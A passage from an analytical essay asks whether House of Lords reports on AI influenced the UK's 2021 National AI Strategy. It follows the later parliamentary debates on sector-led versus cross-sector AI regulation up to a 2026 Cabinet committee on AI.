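The government then wrote that "now is the time to decide" whether the sector-led approach was still right. It warned that regulators might issue contradictory rules or leave gaps between their responsibilities, and that debate might focus on data protection, although the risks were much broader. International bodies were also developing rules for AI across all sectors and might overtake a national effort. The government named three main options: remove existing rules that hold back innovation for no good reason, keep the sector-led approach and strengthen the regulators, or add principles or rules for AI that apply across sectors. It promised to decide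 in a White Paper, a formal policy statement, in early 2022.

The Lords had repeated their support for sector-led regulation only nine months earlier. The government was now less sure of that position than they were, so it is difficult to count this chapter as a success for the 2020 report. The 2018 report was the right one for the strategy to quote, even though the 2020 report made the same point, because the strategy was describing what the government had agreed to in 2018.

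The chapter also differs from the Lords on long-term risk. In 2018 the Lords thought the real risks of AI were more mundane than superintelligence. The UK Government wrote that it took seriously the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence (a system with abilities as broad as a person's) whose aims did not match human ones, and promised work across government to assess that risk. Neither the Lords' 2020 recommendations nor the Roadmap's included anything similar.

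### Three explanations for the overlap

The Lords may have influenced the Strategy directly. Officials had to draft a reply to the 2020 report while they were considering the Roadmap, and in that reply the UK Government told the Lords that the AI Council had echoed their message. Two requests for a strategy within three weeks are harder to refuse than one, so the Lords could have helped the council secure a strategy without contributing to its contents.

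The Strategy's contents give little evidence that the Lords report influenced it directly. Better evidence would be a proposal that only the Lords had made, since the government could have reached other shared proposals independently. The best candidates are a Cabinet committee on AI, a training course run by the ICO, standards written by the CDEI and a list of threatened industries, but the Strategy includes none of them. The proposals it does share with the 2020 report, such as support for data trusts and for foreign researchers, also appear in the Roadmap or in earlier government work.

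This test is imperfect, because the Strategy also omits some of the UK AI Council's distinctive ideas. These include the online academy and a Public Interest Data Bill, which was meant to give people transparency about automated decisions and a say in them, with sanctions when things went wrong. One of the council's more specific ideas, making the Turing Institute the centre of a national network, did survive in the government's plan to make the Institute the hub for research groups around the country. Even this may not have been the council's idea alone, since a UKRI representative told the council in September 2020 that the two bodies had worked to align their messages.

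Influence through people the groups had in common is more plausible than direct influence, but harder to trace. Hall was involved in the 2017 review, the council's work and both Lords inquiries. Dame Patricia Hodgson, another council member, sat on the CDEI's board with Baroness Rock and the Bishop of Oxford. In October Rock reminded witnesses that the 2018 committee had itself recommended "a very clear road map for success", according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee transcript. The council could have got the idea from the Lords long before 2020. But with so few people involved in so much of the same work, ideas could have passed in either direction.

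The 2017 review would explain most of the overlap between the Lords and the council, even if neither influenced the other. Both drew on the review, which had already proposed data trusts and more training. The University of Birmingham (2021) traced the Strategy's origins to that review and the Roadmap. Both bodies could also see what other countries were doing. Global Government Forum's *UK needs an AI strategy, says advisory committee* (2021) reported the council's warning that the UK was the only European country in a leading AI index without a national strategy. Anyone who made that comparison was likely to recommend one. The comparison does not explain why the government waited until March 2021 to agree, since the French and German strategies were already in place by early 2020. The Roadmap is the most likely reason for the timing, though the Lords may also have contributed.

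Unpublished papers could settle more of this. If drafts of the Roadmap from the summer of 2020 already contained the call for a national strategy, the council cannot have taken it from the follow-up inquiry. The contributors' comments would show whether Clement-Jones or Hall carried wording from one group to the other. The best evidence of direct influence would be advice from officials, given to Dowden before 11 March, that the Lords also wanted a strategy.

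## Later Lords debates and what became of the proposals

The Lords did not debate the 2020 report until 25 May 2022, 17 months after its publication and eight months after the Strategy. They met in Grand Committee, where peers discuss a subject away from the main chamber and do not vote. The debate gave them a chance to hear a minister say in public whether the report had made any difference.

### The debate of May 2022

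Lord Clement-Jones reviewed progress under five headings and called the evidence of success "clearly mixed", according to Parallel Parliament (2022). On trust and public understanding, he said there had been too little progress on data trusts and that guidance on their legal structure was urgently needed. On ethics and regulation, he praised the forum in which the ICO worked with three other regulators, but said the promised White Paper had still not appeared. On coordination, he thought the Strategy's objectives were "absolutely spot on", but still wanted a mechanism at the highest level of government to make departments comply. On jobs, he doubted that the government's training schemes matched the scale of the problem. On the UK's place in the world, he thought its strong research too rarely led to large companies, and he feared losing access to European research funding. He did not mention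 the Chief Data Officer.

Two of his claims about the Strategy's origins need correcting. He said that the government had committed itself to a strategy in its response, apparently confusing the response with the announcement seventeen days later. He also said that the Roadmap had made the same recommendation as the Lords, which he described as a Cabinet committee to commission and approve a five-year strategy. The AI Council did ask for a strategy, but not for a Cabinet committee or a five-year term. He may have meant only the strategy, or he may have been remembering the government's response, in which ministers mentioned Cabinet committees while discussing the Roadmap.

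He had changed his mind on regulation. The 2020 report held that cross-cutting rules could not currently tackle the challenges of AI. He now wanted "some horizontality", at least on accountability and transparency, so that the same principles would apply across government and business. One new reason was that the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and British firms that sold to Europe would have to conform to it whatever the UK decided.

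Lord Evans of Weardale, who chaired the Committee on Standards in Public Life, still preferred the sector-led approach. He expected AI to spread to every part of the economy, so each regulator would have to treat it as a normal part of the industry it oversaw. His committee had reached this view in its 2020 report on AI, and he said the 2018 report and Clement-Jones's advice had helped the committee considerably. His statement is firmer evidence of influence than anything in the Strategy, although it concerns the 2018 report's influence on his committee.

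Lord Browne of Ladyton spoke about autonomous weapons. The 2018 committee had thought the subject deserved its own inquiry, but four years later nobody had held one. He said the government's long comparison of definitions alone justified the report's warning about complacency. He then drew a lesson from the Post Office scandal, in which prosecutors used data from faulty accounting software against more than 900 sub-postmasters. Since 1999 the courts had presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Browne wanted the opposite presumption for lethal autonomous weapons.

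Baroness Merron, for Labour, said the debate had shown "what a great catalyst the report has been" for government action. She gave no example and expected the minister to say more. Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, replying for the government, said that ministers had published the Strategy since responding to the report, but he did not link the two. He said the reports would "continue to shape" the government's thinking, which implies that they had already done so. However, ministers often close a debate with this kind of courtesy, and Parkinson named nothing that the Lords had changed.

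### Data, training, jobs and weapons

Parkinson reported some progress on data trusts. A programme at the University of Cambridge was setting up pilots for health data and community data, and the Open Data Institute was leading others. These pilots were a step towards the deployment the Lords had asked for. The Office for AI had also spent more than £1 million on two related research projects. Four years later, when peers debated the case for an AI bill on 4 June 2026, none mentioned data trusts. Those who spoke about data were worried about AI companies copying creative work without payment, or about foreign companies' role in managing public datasets.

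In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to improve regulators' ability to deal with AI, as the minister told peers in Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024). The Lords' training course had the same purpose. The government also asked the main regulators to publish plans for handling the risks and opportunities in their fields. The next government wrote to 19 regulators in January 2026, asking how they would enable safe innovation with AI, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Ministers did not mention the ICO course in either debate. An opposition peer raised the Lords' underlying concern again in July 2026, asking whether regulators had the skills and resources for the extra duties that a cyber security bill would give them (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

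The Lords had wanted the AI Council to study threatened industries, and ministers later arranged similar work through a different body. By June 2026 the government had an AI and Future of Work Unit, in which officials and industry experts monitor the effects of AI on jobs and wages. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister responsible, told the Lords that AI might be changing hiring in some occupations but that the trends had no single cause (Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate on role of AI in society* (2026)). She also announced an AI economics institute. The technology and the labour market had changed a lot since 2020, so ministers had plenty of reasons to create these bodies without consulting the report.

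The Lords had wanted to give more work to two advisory bodies, the AI Council and the CDEI. The government has since closed the AI Council, and in February 2024 it renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. Ministers now get advice mainly from the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

The Lords held the inquiry into AI in weapon systems that Browne had wanted, and the committee reported in December 2023. Peers were still raising the question of responsibility in July 2026, when Lord Houghton asked which body would have the final say over AI in autonomous weapons. The minister did not name one, but referred him to Ministry of Defence guidance on where humans should be involved in decisions. She could not remember the document's title, so she promised to write to him.

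### The White Paper and Lord Holmes's bill

The government published the White Paper, which it had promised for early 2022, in March 2023. Ministers set out five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. They proposed no new regulator and, as Clement-Jones complained, gave the existing ones no new powers. This approach combined two of the options in the Strategy. It added principles that applied to every sector, but regulation remained sector-led because the principles were not binding.

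Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative who had sat on the 2018 committee, introduced a private member's bill on 22 November 2023 to put the White Paper's principles into law, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2023). The bill would also have created an AI authority to work alongside the other regulators, check whether they could all cope with AI, and find the gaps between them. Companies using AI would have needed someone responsible for its safe and unbiased use, though not necessarily a full-time employee, and would have had to tell customers when a product or service used AI.

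Holmes's main example of a gap was recruitment. If an AI system keeps someone off a shortlist, that person may never learn that AI was involved, and has no obvious regulator to complain to. When the Lords debated the bill on 22 March 2024, a Conservative colleague said he had never found a list in the White Paper of all the regulators and what they regulate, though he had searched for one. He thought the search for gaps should be kept even if the rest of the bill was dropped. Another Conservative, Lord Ranger, doubted that any single authority could manage a technology with so many uses, and feared that the one the bill proposed would need enormous resources.

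Clement-Jones backed the bill. He told the House that AI policy had "started so well" in 2017 with the Hall-Pesenti review, to which he said his committee had contributed, and had ended in a "minimalist approach". He now wanted much more than some regulation across sectors, and supported general rules based on risk together with specific rules for sectors such as finance.

The minister argued that a law passed too early could fail to deal with the risks, burden companies disproportionately, or quickly go out of date. He expected the government would eventually have to place a legal duty on regulators to take account of the principles, but first wanted to see how regulators managed without one. Labour's spokesperson had said earlier in the debate that a Labour government "would act decisively and not delay".

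The bill reached its third reading in the Lords on 10 May 2024, shortly before a general election ended that Parliament. Holmes reintroduced it on 4 March 2025, as UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) records.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Labour won the election with a manifesto that promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. In July 2025 the science minister, Lord Vallance, told peers that most AI should stay with existing regulators, because "they are the experts". But he accepted that some aspects needed looking at across AI as a whole, and said the government was preparing to consult on a bill "that would go across" (Parallel Parliament (2025)). In November a minister would not confirm when any bill might come (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025)). Two months later Clement-Jones pointed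 out that, 18 months after the election, there was still no consultation or draft bill (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)).

The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's plans for new laws, did not include an AI bill. The government instead proposed a bill on regulation and growth that would let companies test new products in controlled conditions. Holmes then secured the 4 June debate on the case for a cross-sector law. Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, asked Lloyd why the government had changed its plans.

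Lloyd answered that AI has so many applications that the regulator of each market is best placed to judge the risks to its consumers and the state of competition. Lorna Gratton had given the Lords much the same reason in October 2020. Lloyd added that general laws on data protection and online safety already covered some uses of AI. Holmes asked what happens in a field that has no competent regulator. Lloyd replied that consistency is not always the most important aim, since an energy regulator, for example, also has to think about cutting carbon emissions. That is a fair point about regulated fields, but it does not answer Holmes's question.

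Few speakers defended the government's position as it stood. Harper wanted existing regulators to keep responsibility for AI, but with a short law obliging them to apply common principles. Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, thought one AI regulator could not cover health, defence, education and the media. Lord Young of Acton opposed further regulation because he thought small companies, unlike large ones, could not afford compliance departments. On the other side, Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, found that the problems AI raises for lawyers, such as confidentiality, bias and automated decisions, were the same as in other sectors. He concluded that one set of principles should govern all sectors, with adjustments for each. Clement-Jones cited Ada Lovelace Institute research in which 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers.

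Several peers raised a problem that had hardly featured in 2020: sector regulators deal with AI once it is used in their sector, but the most powerful models are general-purpose, and some of their dangers arise during development. Lord Watson of Invergowrie gave the example of Claude Mythos, which its developer, Anthropic, had withheld from public release because of what it could do. He did not want to rely on every company showing the same restraint. Lloyd pointed to the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models and whose findings had led companies to strengthen their safeguards. But a peer pointed out in July that the institute cannot compel companies to cooperate. Lord Tarassenko had drafted a bill to give it a basis in law, partly so that a future government could not simply close it.

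This is a stronger objection to the sector-led approach than those the Lords heard in 2020, because better training for regulators would not remove it. The government has still kept the approach. Lloyd said in January 2026 that it was prepared to take further action (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI*, 2026), and in July the minister said that it would legislate if it found gaps. Governments of both parties have defended something close to what the Lords committee recommended in 2018, while the committee's chair has argued against them. The committee made its recommendation on the condition that regulators had the resources and powers they needed, and much of the argument since has been about whether they do.

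None of the speakers on 4 June cited the 2018 or 2020 report, although two of them had helped to write the first. Nobody cited either report in the exchanges of July 2025, January 2026 or July 2026 over how the government should regulate AI. By then, an old report favouring sector-led regulation would have been of little use to Clement-Jones and Holmes and of more use to ministers.

The 2018 report did come up the next day, in a debate on AI and society that the Archbishop of Canterbury had called. Clement-Jones said that the OECD, the G20 and other international bodies had since incorporated the substance of the committee's five ethical principles, which the Bishop of Oxford had proposed, into their own. The OECD and the G20 adopted their principles in 2019, so the report could have influenced them. But as Carly Kind had told the Lords, many ethical codes agreed with one another by 2020,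 so a resemblance between any two is weak evidence of influence.

### A Cabinet committee in 2026

The Lords' most distinctive proposal in 2020 was a Cabinet committee to direct policy on AI and data. The closest equivalent in 2021 was the National Science and Technology Council, a group of senior ministers chaired by the prime minister, but AI was only part of its remit. The Bishop of Oxford said in the May 2022 debate that there was still no robust body to coordinate AI policy. Four years later, after the King's Speech, he asked where the government's strategic approach to AI was (Church in Parliament's *King's Speech Debate* (2026)). In the June debate Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat, supported creating a committee modelled on COBRA, the government's emergency committee, to anticipate problems with AI.

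On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He was giving evidence to the House of Commons Liaison Committee, not its Lords counterpart (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives the Cabinet committee's purpose as "to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". Having the prime minister as chair fits the Lords' view that coordination "must start at the top".

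There is no sign that Burnham took the idea from the Lords. His office did not mention them in its announcement. In the transcript of the session, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham said his new approach to AI came from the AI Security Institute, the companies developing AI and conversations with other leaders. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs questioning him, said that Burnham's principles for AI safety echoed a report Byrne and his colleagues had published two weeks earlier, but nobody made a similar claim for the Lords.

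Burnham's reasons were also different. The Lords were worried in 2020 that too many public bodies were working on AI without anyone directing them, while Burnham was worried that companies might soon have AI systems that could improve themselves without human direction. He also told MPs that public and private organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. His office did not mention a five-year strategy or local government's use of AI, both of which the Lords had wanted their committee to cover.
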